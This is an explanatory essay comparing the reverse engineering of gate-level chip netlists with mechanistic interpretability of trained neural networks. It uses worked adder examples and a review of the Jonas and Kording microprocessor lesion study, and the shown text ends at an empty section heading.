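# Gate-level netlist reverse engineering as a model for neural network interpretability

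## Background on netlists and trained networks

Hardware reverse engineering means finding out what a chip does from the chip itself, without its designers' files. Most of that work uses a gate-level netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and storage elements and the wires that connect them. A simulator can run the netlist and reproduce the chip's behaviour, but a person can hardly read it. The netlist of a large modern chip has millions of elements, and Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering*, call it an incomprehensible "sea of gates".

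Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, has a similar starting point. Researchers can read every number in a trained neural network and try to work out what computation the network performs. They usually compare this to decompiling software, which means turning machine code back into readable source code. Reverse engineering a netlist is another possible comparison, and judging it requires some vocabulary from both fields.

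### Gates, flip-flops and the clock

Each wire in a digital chip carries either 0 or 1. A gate computes one output from a few input wires. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and a two-input XOR gate when its inputs differ. A NOT gate inverts its input, and a NAND gate outputs the opposite of an AND gate. Gates have no memory, so a gate's output depends only on its current inputs, apart from a short delay after an input changes.

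Flip-flops provide a chip's memory, each storing one bit. They are controlled by a clock signal, which alternates between 0 and 1 at a steady rate. At each rising edge of the clock, a flip-flop copies the value on its input wire and holds it until the next rising edge. So in each clock cycle, gates compute new values from the stored ones, and the flip-flops then store the new values.

Engineers think in units larger than single gates and wires. A word is an ordered group of wires that together carry one value, such as a 32-bit number, and a register is a group of flip-flops that stores one word. A module is a group of gates that performs one function and has a definable boundary. A designer had these three groupings in mind, but the gates work the same whether or not anyone knows about them. A fourth grouping, the fan-in cone of a wire, is defined by the wiring alone. It contains all the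 gates that can affect the wire, traced back to inputs or flip-flops.

### From source code to gates

Designers rarely place gates by hand. They write source code that describes a chip at the register-transfer level (RTL), as word-level registers and the operations between them. *A primer on digital circuit synthesis*, part of the manual for the open-source design tool Yosys, gives the one-line example `y <= a + b`, triggered at each rising clock edge. In simulation, the line runs once per edge, like a program statement. The hardware built from it contains an adder that computes a + b continuously and flip-flops that store the result at each edge.

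Synthesis is the automatic translation of RTL into an optimised gate-level netlist. YosysHQ's *Synthesis starter* follows a small queue design through this process. The queue holds up to 256 values of 8 bits each and has three counters, for the write position, the read position and the number of values waiting.

In the first stage, elaboration, the tool reads the source, fills in parameters such as the queue's length, and works out which modules the design uses. It turns each clocked assignment into a register and each `if` into a multiplexer, which passes on one of two inputs depending on a control signal. At this point a `+` in the source is still a single word-level element.

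Next, the tool flattens the design, replacing every module with its contents so that it can optimise across the former module boundaries. In the walkthrough, the read counter's contents become part of the surrounding design, and the wire that left the counter merges with the wire it fed.

The tool then optimises the circuit. The source adds 1 to an 8-bit address using 32-bit arithmetic, so the tool removes 24 of the adder's 32 output bits. It also folds some multiplexers into the registers they feed.

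The last stage is mapping, in which the tool replaces the remaining elements with ones that physically exist on the target. For a custom chip, these are ready-made gates from the manufacturer's library. YosysHQ's walkthrough instead targets a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture. On that chip, the basic element is a small lookup table that can hold any function of four inputs. Mapping to either target removes the word-level view of the design. Yosys' *Technology mapping* notes that information about a design's coarse-grained structure is lost once the tool maps it to single-bit gates.

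The tallies before and after conversion show roughly how much the design changes. The top module of the queue begins as nine elements, two of them copies of the counter module, plus three blocks of control code that the tool has yet to convert. The result has 138 entries, including 58 lookup tables, 26 carry elements and 51 flip-flops. Of the flip-flops, 25 are of a type with reset and enable inputs. Someone with the source can immediately tell that these hold two 8-bit addresses and a 9-bit count, but the final tally gives only their total. Some of the new logic doesn't correspond to any line of the source. The FPGA's memory block has undefined behaviour when a read and a write hit the same address in the same cycle, so the tool adds logic around it to restore what the source specified.

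### A 4-bit adder, from equations to a netlist

Addition makes a good worked example because it is small and comes back in both fields. Take `y = a + b` for 4-bit words. Binary addition goes column by column, as on paper, and the element that handles one column is a full adder. It takes one bit of a, one bit of b and the carry c from the column to the right, and it computes

sum = a XOR b XOR c

carry = ab + bc + ca

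where, in the usual notation for logic, ab means a AND b, and + means OR. The sum is 1 when an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and the carry is 1 when at least two are. YosysHQ's reference for its arithmetic elements has the same carry formula in code, and a version of the Yosys source hosted by Libre-Chip builds an adder as a loop with one full adder per bit, each handing its carry to the next.

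When the circuit adds 6 and 3, its inputs are a = 0110 and b = 0011. The rightmost column has bits 0 and 1 and carry-in 0, so it gives sum 1 and carry 0. The next has bits 1 and 1 and carry-in 0, and gives sum 0 and carry 1. The third has bits 1 and 0 and carry-in 1, and gives sum 0 and carry 1. The last has bits 0 and 0 and carry-in 1, and gives sum 1. The result is 1001, which is 9.

A full adder written out directly needs seven two-input gates: two XORs for the sum, and three ANDs and two ORs for the carry. Four of them make 28 gates, in four identical slices. Synthesis then simplifies the slices in different ways. The rightmost column never receives a carry, so its sum reduces to a XOR b and its carry to ab. Since y has only four bits, nothing uses the carry out of the leftmost column, and the optimiser deletes the gates that compute it, leaving 18 gates in total. The carry also equals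 ab + c(a XOR b), and the sum already uses a gate for a XOR b, so each of the two middle columns can drop two more gates. The adder now has 14 gates, and its four slices have three different structures.

Then comes the gate library. Some targets, as the Yosys primer notes, offer little beyond NAND, NOR and NOT gates and flip-flops. Restricted to NAND and NOT, one standard construction of this adder takes 31 gates. Nine of them, in arbitrary order and with the kind of names that an extraction tool might assign, look like this:

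```
n34 = NAND(n41, n52)
n08 = NAND(n12, n41)
n26 = NAND(n63, n52)
n41 = NAND(n12, n30)
n88 = NAND(n19, n26)
n77 = NAND(n30, n41)
n52 = NAND(n15, n63)
n15 = NAND(n08, n77)
n19 = NAND(n15, n52)
```

These nine lines describe one full adder. Wires n12 and n30 are the second bits of a and b, n63 is the incoming carry, n88 is the sum and n34 is the outgoing carry. A reader could confirm this by checking all eight input combinations, but someone would first have to pick these lines out of a list of millions and guess that they belong together. The nine gates also can't be split into a sum part and a carry part, because the gate driving n41 contributes to both. Other netlists can do the same job. In a chain of full adders, the last column can't be completed until every earlier carry has been computed. To avoid this delay, a tool can substitute a lookahead carry unit, which keeps the function the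 same but computes the carries faster, using different logic and mostly different wiring.

Albartus and colleagues list three things that are missing from a netlist when analysis begins: module boundaries, hierarchy, and descriptive names. The netlist doesn't mark where the adder ends and its neighbours begin. A full adder sits inside an adder, which may sit inside an arithmetic unit inside a processor, but a flattened netlist by definition has none of these levels. The second bit of a is labelled only n12. The analyst has to infer all of this missing information from the connections and the function of each gate, which remain in the netlist.

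### Where netlists come from and why people analyse them

There are two main routes to a netlist. The first starts from a physical chip and destroys it. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 peer-reviewed papers on hardware reverse engineering, divides this route into five stages. Analysts remove the package, usually with acid, and strip the chip layer by layer. They photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope, which captures only a small tile at a time. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scan can include 1,000 separate images. Software stitches the tiles together and stacks the layers. Image recognition then finds wires, transistors and the connections between layers, often by matching regions against pictures of known gates, and a final step traces the wires from gate to gate.

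The second route applies to FPGAs, which load their configuration from a file called the bitstream. An analyst reads the file out of the memory chip next to the FPGA, decrypts it if necessary and converts it into a netlist. Vendors typically keep secret which bit controls which element. Researchers work this out by generating many designs with the vendor's software, moving one element or changing its function, and comparing the resulting files. Albartus and colleagues also mention easier sources, such as leaked layout files or a purchased design block that is already a netlist.

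Neither route reliably produces an error-free netlist. Dust, uneven polishing and closely spaced wires all cause recognition errors, and Karadağ and colleagues report that a perfect result takes several samples of the same chip. Yet almost all netlist analysis algorithms assume a netlist without errors, so their success rates apply to an easier problem than analyzing a netlist recovered from chip images. Karadağ and colleagues also find academic work well behind industry. The chips in the papers they surveyed mostly belong to manufacturing generations introduced between 1999 and 2010, and no paper handles the newest type of transistor.

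Much of the demand for reverse engineering comes from distrust of the supply chain. Many companies in different countries help design and manufacture a chip, and any of them could insert a hardware Trojan, a malicious addition to the design. Buyers also want to verify third-party parts before using them and to detect counterfeits. Companies look for patent infringement and study competitors' products, which Albartus and colleagues describe as common practice and legal in the United States and the European Union. People who want to steal a design or find a good place for a Trojan can use the same skills.

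### The four steps of netlist analysis

Karadağ and colleagues organise the analysis of a netlist into four steps: partitioning, module identification, algorithmic recovery and sensemaking.

Partitioning sorts gates and flip-flops into groups. Some methods look for large functional blocks, assuming that connections are denser inside a module than between modules. Others look for words, using the fact that a word's bits tend to share control signals and have similar logic around them. For the adder, a successful method would group the four flip-flops that hold y.

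Module identification assigns a function to a group. An analyst may compare the group with a library of known parts or look for telltale patterns such as carry chains. The analyst also has to find the order of the bits, and can use arithmetic to do so, because the lowest bit of a can affect all four bits of y, while the highest can affect only one. The analyst can then test a hypothesis, such as "this is a 4-bit adder", by equivalence checking, or proving that two designs give the same output on every possible input.

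Once the modules are labelled, the next step is algorithmic recovery, which means working out what they do together over many clock cycles. An adder whose output feeds back to its input through a register might be a running total or a counter, depending on what controls it. The control is often a finite-state machine, a system with finitely many states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the input. In one project that the survey describes, this step produced a Python program that replicated the hardware's behaviour.

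In sensemaking, the analyst interprets the recovered algorithm in its setting. For example, a counter might limit password attempts, and somebody may have left a way to reset it. The survey found only manual analysis by domain experts for this step.

In practice, analysts' work is less orderly than the four steps suggest. Hepp and colleagues describe the functional side of reverse engineering as exploratory, with no fixed sequence and a strong dependence on the analyst's goal. Karadağ and colleagues themselves acknowledge that partitioning and identification often proceed together. Most research concerns the first two steps, and methods from different papers can seldom be combined, because one needs cleaner input than another can produce. The field has mainly automated the recovery of parts, and people still have to infer purpose from them.

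### Neurons, weights and features

A neural network is also a set of simple elements joined by connections, but these connections carry numbers with many possible values instead of single bits. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, usually adds a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. One common function replaces negative totals with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron's output on a given input is called its activation. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs on example data are good enough. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

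The rightmost column of the adder, which has no incoming carry, makes a convenient toy network. Let the inputs a and b be 0 or 1, and give the network two neurons:

neuron 1 = max(0, a + b)

neuron 2 = max(0, a + b − 1)

Here + is ordinary addition. The network's two outputs are sum = neuron 1 − 2 × neuron 2 and carry = neuron 2. The weights are set by hand for clarity, and training could produce quite different weights that work equally well.

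| a, b | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Carry | Sum with neuron 2 set to 0 | Carry with neuron 2 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. If one plots the two activations as a point in a plane, the feature "both bits are 1" lies along the axis of neuron 2, so one can read it from that neuron alone. "Exactly one bit is 1" is also a feature, but reading it takes neuron 1 minus twice neuron 2. That direction lies along neither axis, so someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would miss it.

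A neural circuit is a subgraph of a trained network that is said to carry out one computation. The neural circuit for the carry consists of the two inputs, neuron 2, the carry output and the connections between them. The neural circuit for the sum contains both neurons, so the two neural circuits share neuron 2, much as the full adder's sum and carry logic share the gate that drives n41.

Ablation means removing or overwriting a component to see how the behaviour changes. The last two columns of the table show the outputs when neuron 2 is stuck at 0. Both outputs are wrong when both bits are 1, and neither changes otherwise. The neuron therefore matters to both computations, but the experiment doesn't show what it computes. A researcher who had tried only the first three rows would have concluded that the neuron does nothing.

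The toy network has as many neurons as it needs. Larger networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, which is known as superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations may be negative, and it must represent three features, namely whether a text mentions cats, tax or rain. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. If a text mentions only cats, the measurement along the cat direction is 1 and the other two are −½, which a cutoff at 0 turns into 0, so all three features are read correctly. If the text mentions cats and tax, the measurements along those two directions are only ½ each. If it mentions all three subjects, the directions cancel and both activations are 0. The scheme therefore works well when features rarely occur together. However, it makes the network harder to interpret because hardly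 any neuron has a single meaning. In this example, at least one of the two neurons responds to all three subjects.

In practice, single neurons often respond to several kinds of feature. Sharkey and colleagues review a series of studies that found this, and report that attention heads, a larger component of language models, do the same. They conclude that networks do not naturally decompose into the parts of their architecture. A hardware analyst doesn't have this difficulty, because a NAND gate's function is known even when its purpose is obscure, and a wire in a netlist carries one bit. But an interpretability researcher with the model file has every weight exactly, without the errors that dust can introduce when a netlist is recovered from images of a chip.

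Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering of any kind into three steps: decompose the object into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. The first two correspond fairly closely to partitioning and module identification in netlists. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this approach with concept-based interpretability, where the researcher starts with a concept and looks for components that correspond to it. A hardware analyst may similarly search a netlist for a known adder from a library. Such a search works only if the candidates include what is actually there. This is often true of hardware, because engineers reuse standard parts, but training a network may produce a solution that no engineer would have put in a library.

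## The comparison with compiled programs

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 to distinguish his work from methods that highlight the pixels an image classifier relies on. In 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave the first explicit definition, which included the comparison with decompiling binaries, compiled programs that a processor can run directly. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) repeats the comparison but notes that most research addresses only parts of the goal of reverse engineering a network.

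### Olah's argument about variables

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, calls the analogy a deep one and sets out its parts in a table:

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Parameters (the weights and added constants) |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture (the fixed arrangement that the parameters fill in) |
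| Program state or memory | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

Olah's argument starts from the number of possible inputs. Two 32-bit numbers can form 2⁶⁴ pairs, about 18 billion billion, which is too many for anyone to understand a function by going through every case. A programmer can still understand code that adds the two numbers, because the code is a short description that covers every case. A network's parameters are also a finite description, though a very long one, and he expects reading them to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program. The same argument applies to a netlist, which is also a finite description.

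A line such as `y = x + 5` means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Someone reverse engineering a binary has to divide the memory into variables and then work out what each represents. Similarly, a weight in a neural network describes how one activation affects another, so it means little to someone who doesn't know what the two activations represent. Olah suggests that finding understandable variables is arguably the central task of interpretability.

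To look for features, a researcher needs a basis, which is a set of axes for describing activations. The obvious choice is one axis per neuron, and Olah argues that the function applied at each neuron often makes this choice natural. For example, two neurons that replace negative totals with 0 turn the totals (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the point 45 degrees counterclockwise before applying the function, and rotating it back afterwards, gives (1, −1) again. The neuron axes therefore affect the computation, which makes training more likely to line features up with them. Olah compares this to a processor whose instructions work on bytes, which encourages programmers to keep related information in the same byte.

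He concedes that many neurons respond to several unrelated features, as expected under superposition, and calls this a "really tricky problem". He also considers variables more important than modules. A program written as one giant function might be hard to follow, but the thought of one whose memory doesn't divide into coherent variables terrifies him.

### Nanda's notes of a call with Yona

In December 2022, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes from his call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona. Nanda had thought reverse engineers aimed to turn a whole program back into source code. Yona told him that this is rarely the goal and usually a waste of time. An expert instead runs the program on many inputs, guesses how it might work, and reads only the parts that could confirm or refute the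 guess.

Much of the skill lies in finding those parts. Floating-point multiplication, for example, is rare in most code but common in image decompression. If the image-handling code calls a block that does a lot of it, that block is probably a decompressor. In Yona's other example, a program shows a pop-up after a wrong serial number. The analyst pauses the program wherever it calls the Windows function `MessageBoxA`, sees which call produced the pop-up, and traces back to the code that checked the number.

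Based on this, Nanda proposed training a small network on a behaviour, learning how it works, and scanning a large network for the same pattern. Hardware analysts do something similar when they match part of a netlist against a library of known modules.

The "big disanalogy" in the notes is that software usually represents its inputs in standard ways, whereas finding the representations in a neural network is very hard. An analyst who knows that a program handles images can expect to find a height, a width and pixel values. Olah considers finding the representations central, so the software comparison is weakest for the most important task. Yona also has a habit of thinking like the programmer who wrote the code, but a trained network's weights have no such author.

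### What a stripped binary still contains

Developers often strip a binary before release, which removes most of its function and variable names. Even then, an analyst has more to work with than in a netlist.

Processor manufacturers usually document their instruction sets, so a standard tool can translate the bytes into assembly language, a readable list of instructions. Yona considers this the easy part, although he has also encountered binaries for unknown processors. The processor behaves as if it executes instructions one at a time, and the analyst can stop at any instruction and inspect the call stack, which records the functions that are waiting for others to finish. Call and return instructions show where most functions begin and end, though compilers obscure some boundaries by copying short functions into the code that uses them. Calling conventions determine where a function finds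 its inputs and puts its result. The binary also keeps the names of some outside functions, such as `MessageBoxA`, because the operating system needs them to connect the program to those functions.

A function that adds two 32-bit numbers shows how much this helps. On a 64-bit ARM processor, of the kind found in most phones, it can compile to two instructions:

```
add  w0, w0, w1
ret
```

An analyst can read the operation from the first line. The letter w means the values are 32 bits wide. By convention, the two inputs arrive in registers 0 and 1, and the result goes back in register 0.

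The 4-bit adder in the previous section took 31 NAND and NOT gates, and the same construction takes 283 gates for 32 bits. None of these gates is labeled "add", and the netlist doesn't record the adder's width, which wires belong to which number, or which wire carries the lowest bit. The processor also contains an adder made of gates, but a programmer can ignore these gates because the instruction set gives the whole group a name.

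The contrast is less stark in some real cases. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023) recovered a netlist of 5,046 elements from an iPhone 7 FPGA that controls the vibrations used to simulate button presses. The netlist included 422 carry elements, chains of which strongly suggest arithmetic. Compilers can also hide arithmetic, for instance by replacing a multiplication with shifts and additions.

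### Earlier uses of the hardware comparison

Nobody appears to have argued in full that netlists are a better model for interpretability than binaries. Nanda's notes mention hardware reverse engineering, but they describe disturbing a running chip, for example by cutting its power so that it fails to fetch a stored password. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applies neuroscience methods to a microprocessor, but its purpose is to evaluate those methods.

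In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit come closer to the netlist analogy. They trained small networks on logical formulas and, for some of them, recovered the complete computation from the pattern of positive, negative and near-zero weights, without examining activations. Red Hat's *How neural networks might actually think* (2025), by the same researchers, compares this to reading a circuit's wiring diagram instead of measuring its voltages. They do not discuss netlist tools.

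A stronger position is that trained networks are Boolean circuits, which in theoretical computer science are arrangements of logic gates without loops. On this view, networks use finely graded numbers mainly because training works by small adjustments. Supporters can point out that computers store these numbers in a limited number of bits, and that many networks work nearly as well with fewer bits. But any program on a digital computer also runs on gates, so these facts don't show that gates are the right level for understanding a network. Translating a network literally would turn each multiplication into hundreds of gates or more.

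*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) traces the comparison between neural networks and Boolean functions back to some of the earliest results in the field. Those results mainly concern what networks can compute, not how to find out what a given network does compute. If anything, the theory is discouraging, because nobody has proved that problems whose solutions are easy to check ever need a number of gates that grows faster than linearly with the length of the input. Small Boolean circuits might therefore solve hard problems in ways that no one has thought of, and a compact network needn't contain a simple algorithm.

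### Eight points for judging the two comparisons

The full case for netlists has to be assembled from two separate literatures, one on chips and one on networks. An FPGA fits Olah's table about as well as a processor does. Its bitstream corresponds to the parameters and the unconfigured chip to the architecture. The differences show up in the details:

| Point | Stripped binary | Flattened netlist | Trained network |
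|---|---|---|---|
| Order of work | One instruction after another | All gates at once; flip-flops update on the clock | All neurons in a layer at once, layer by layer |
| What one element reveals | An operation and the width of its values | A function of a few bits | A weighted sum and a simple function |
| Where purpose comes from | The instruction and its place in the sequence | The connections | The connections and their weights |
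| Boundaries | Most functions recoverable | None marked | Layers marked; functional modules may not exist |
| Finding the variables | Mostly standard sizes and formats | Wires to group and put in order | Directions to discover |
| Possible values | Discrete | 0 or 1 | Finely graded |
| Roles | One variable at a time per location | One fixed function per wire | Often several features per neuron |
| Origin | People wrote the source | People wrote the source | Training set the weights |

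The first five rows mostly favour the netlist, and they suggest testable claims. Without an instruction stream, an analyst has to work from a graph. *Highway to HAL* (2019), which introduced an open-source framework for netlist analysis, points out that general graph algorithms can then be used. If trained networks resemble netlists, such algorithms should find meaningful groups in them too. One obstacle is that a neuron may take input from every neuron in the previous layer, while a gate usually has only a few inputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have simpler neural circuits when training leaves the vast majority of weights at zero.

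Reordering a system's parts also tests whether their purpose comes from their connections. A netlist's gates can be listed in any order without changing what the circuit computes, and the same is true of the neurons in a layer, provided that their weights move with them. Reordering a program's instructions usually breaks it. Interpretability researchers already rely on connections. For example, *Zoom In* defines a neural circuit as a set of features and the weights between them.

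The claim that grouping is the main problem is harder to settle. In a netlist, the analyst has to recover something like Olah's variables from single wires, whereas a binary's instructions already work on whole words. If grouping is also the main problem in networks, finding the right features should make the rest of the analysis much easier. Grouping helps only up to a point in hardware, where Klix and colleagues still needed expert knowledge to assign meaning to the recovered values.

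The last three rows contain the main objections to the netlist comparison. They apply to binaries as well, so they don't make decompilation the better model.

Networks are not discrete in the way that gates are. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) counts a neuron as Boolean if it takes at most two values across all 0-or-1 inputs, because one could then relabel those values 0 and 1. Neurons in standard networks typically fail this test, as does neuron 1 in the previous section's toy network, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2.

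Neurons can also have several roles at once. Red Hat describes a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons that learned to detect whether both members of any of eight input pairs were 1. Six neurons respond to the pair x3 and x11, and one of them, neuron 4, also responds to three other pairs. When only x3 and x11 are 1, all six activate. When only x3 and x4 are 1, which isn't one of the pairs, just two of the six activate, so the network can usually tell the cases apart by combining several neurons. Gates can serve several purposes too, as the one driving n41 does in the full adder, but n41 always equals the NAND of the same two wires. Neuron 4's activation alone isn't enough to tell which of its four pairs is present, and a tool that puts each neuron in exactly one group would miss three of its four roles.

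The remaining objection is that chips, like ordinary software, do things because people designed them to. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, stresses that generative AI differs from ordinary software in this respect.

A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street illustrates how much a designer can help an analyst. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes the puzzle, a network that its creator built by hand out of logic gates, and the student who solved it. The student treated the network as a graph, removed neurons that only passed a value along, and merged duplicates. These and similar simplifications cut the graph from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. Klix and colleagues had simplified the iPhone netlist in much the same way, removing 594 elements that only passed a signal along and 353 duplicate gates. The student then tried a SAT solver, a program that searches for values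 that satisfy a set of logical conditions, but the problem was still too large.

He made progress by asking what a person would have put in such a puzzle. He suspected a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is hard to reverse, and noticed that the layer widths repeated the same pattern 32 times. He ran several common hash functions on the same inputs as the network and found that the results of one, MD5, matched the network's second-to-last layer.

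## Neuroscience methods tried on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods neuroscientists use on brains to a chip that engineers understand completely, to see whether those methods would lead to the known design. Interpretability researchers use closely related methods. Jonas and Kording deliberately avoided the kind of guess about a designer's intentions that solved Jane Street's puzzle.

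The idea appeared earlier in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014), which describes an imaginary neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. All the computers with a faulty display have a damaged video card, so she concludes that the card is necessary for video, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

### The chip and the games

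The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran the Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 had already reverse engineered it from physical samples, using hot sulfuric acid and a light microscope. Their netlist has 3,510 transistors and is one level more detailed than a gate-level netlist, since each gate consists of a few transistors. It is accurate enough that a simulator using it can run Atari games.

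Jonas and Kording had the chip's complete wiring, a recording of every transistor and the ability to alter any of them. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and lacked joystick hardware, so the runs cover only the first ten seconds after start-up.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also describes in advance what a satisfying answer would look like. It would explain that the processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and directs its registers and arithmetic unit to carry it out. It would also explain that the arithmetic unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of gates, which are made of transistors.

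### Breaking one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists call damage to part of a brain a lesion, and they infer what the part does from what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording lesioned a microprocessor by forcing one transistor permanently on, then started each game. If the chip never drew a game's first frame, they counted it as unable to run that game.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
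|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors in the third row implement simple functions, such as full adders, that any program can use. For this reason, Jonas and Kording call the apparent finding that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors "grossly misleading".

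The 4-bit adder from the first section shows how a shared part can look specialised. It has three internal carries, worth 2, 4 and 8. Suppose a lesion holds the carry worth 4 at 0, as a transistor that is stuck on often does to a wire in this kind of chip. The sum 6 + 3 then comes out as 5, but sums that don't need this carry, such as 4 + 8, are still correct.

Now imagine three games that use the adder while starting up. Game A counts by ones and draws its first frame when it reaches 10. Game B counts by fours to 12, and Game C counts by ones to 3. Without the carry worth 4, Game A gets as far as 3, adds 1 and lands back on 0, so it never draws anything. The other two games start normally. Breaking each carry in turn gives these results:

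| Carry stuck at 0 | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 2 | Fails | Starts | Fails |
| Worth 4 | Fails | Starts | Starts |
| Worth 8 | Fails | Fails | Starts |

The three carries do the same job in neighbouring columns, but on this evidence the carry worth 4 seems to belong to Game A, the carry worth 2 to Games A and C, and the carry worth 8 to Games A and B. This pattern comes from the numbers that each game adds. A fourth game that counted by ones to 5 would also need the carry worth 4.

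The same lesion would be informative if the experimenter could choose the inputs. With the carry worth 4 stuck at 0, the adder's answer is 4 too low for 96 of its 256 possible input pairs. These are the pairs in which the numbers formed by each input's last two bits add up to 4 or more. That pattern nearly identifies the faulty part. Jonas and Kording agree that they would have learned much more from lesions if they had controlled the exact code the processor was running. They chose not to because neuroscientists have no such control over an animal.

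The 1,565 transistors with no effect are hard to interpret too. The test ends at the first frame, so a transistor that matters only later in a game counts as unnecessary.

### What the other methods appeared to show

The remaining methods mostly look for patterns in recorded activity. Granger causality, for example, tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal's future, beyond what the second signal's own past already predicts.

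| Method | Apparent finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering transistors by their wiring | Several types, arranged in regular patterns | The chip has one physical type of transistor, though some clusters match real jobs |
| Tuning curves | Some transistors respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
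| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs look almost independent, but larger groups are coordinated, as in brains | The interactions between transistors are very simple |
| Average activity by region | Each region has its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality between regions | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds arithmetic results; in Pitfall the accumulator doesn't affect the registers | The first claim is true and the second is false |
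| Dimensionality reduction | Six patterns summarise the activity, and some follow the clock or the signal that switches between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but finding them explains little about the processing |

Jonas and Kording suspect that the transistors with tuning curves for screen brightness were following differences between stages of the game, which also affect brightness. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar problem in neural networks, which can encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. A researcher who can read a property from a network's activations still has to show that the network uses it.

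Dimensionality reduction did better because it recovered real signals. But Jonas and Kording chose by hand the number of patterns that gave the most interpretable results. They then compared the patterns with a list of 25 known signals, and someone studying a brain or a trained network doesn't have such a list.

### The same chip as a netlist problem

A netlist analyst would start from the wiring and wouldn't need to run a game, so the result wouldn't depend on which game was in the console. After grouping the transistors into gates, the analyst could group storage elements by their shared control signals and test whether the surrounding logic computes known Boolean functions, such as a full adder's sum and carry.

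Jonas and Kording came fairly close to this. They ran their wiring method on the part of the chip that contains three registers, and one cluster consisted of the transistors that connect those registers to a shared set of data wires. But they only identified types of transistor and didn't try to work out what function any group computes. They remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known the processor has them.

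The netlist analyst's advantage therefore comes partly from knowing what engineers tend to build, which may not help with other systems. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* says that a module-by-module description of the chip might satisfy an electrical engineer, but points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy can summarise it. It is similarly unclear what a trained network's modules are, or whether a hierarchy can summarise the network.

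### Wang and Kording's return to the chip

In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) used the same simulator and games. They disturbed one transistor at a time and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle, a more precise measure than whether a game starts. They repeated this at 320 moments, leaving out transistors whose activity duplicated another's.

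The effect of a disturbance depended heavily on when it happened. Disturbing transistor 452 affected many others at one moment but only a few at an earlier one. It influences a wire connected to the clock, which explains why it can affect so many transistors, and Wang and Kording attribute the variation partly to the console's separate graphics chip. Disturbing transistor 134 changed nothing at the moment they tested it, although its wires lead to other transistors, so a single lesion at one moment would have given a poor idea of either transistor's influence.

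Wang and Kording also used these disturbances to identify true causal pairs, against which they tested methods that infer causes from recordings alone. True pairs are rare, around 300 out of 36,000 in one stretch of activity. They scored each method by how well it ranked true pairs above false ones (a perfect score is 1). On Donkey Kong, Granger causality averaged 0.13, the same as plain correlation. A transformer trained on pairs from one half of the chip averaged 0.48 on the other half, and it did about as well on the two games it hadn't seen. This is a large improvement, but it requires thousands of known causal pairs from the same chip. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists the simulator as a test set for such methods.

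Wang and Kording couldn't read cause and effect directly from the transistor netlist, because it shows which transistors are connected but not which end of a connection is the cause. A gate-level netlist mostly removes this problem, since it marks each gate's inputs and output.

### Does the warning apply to neural networks?

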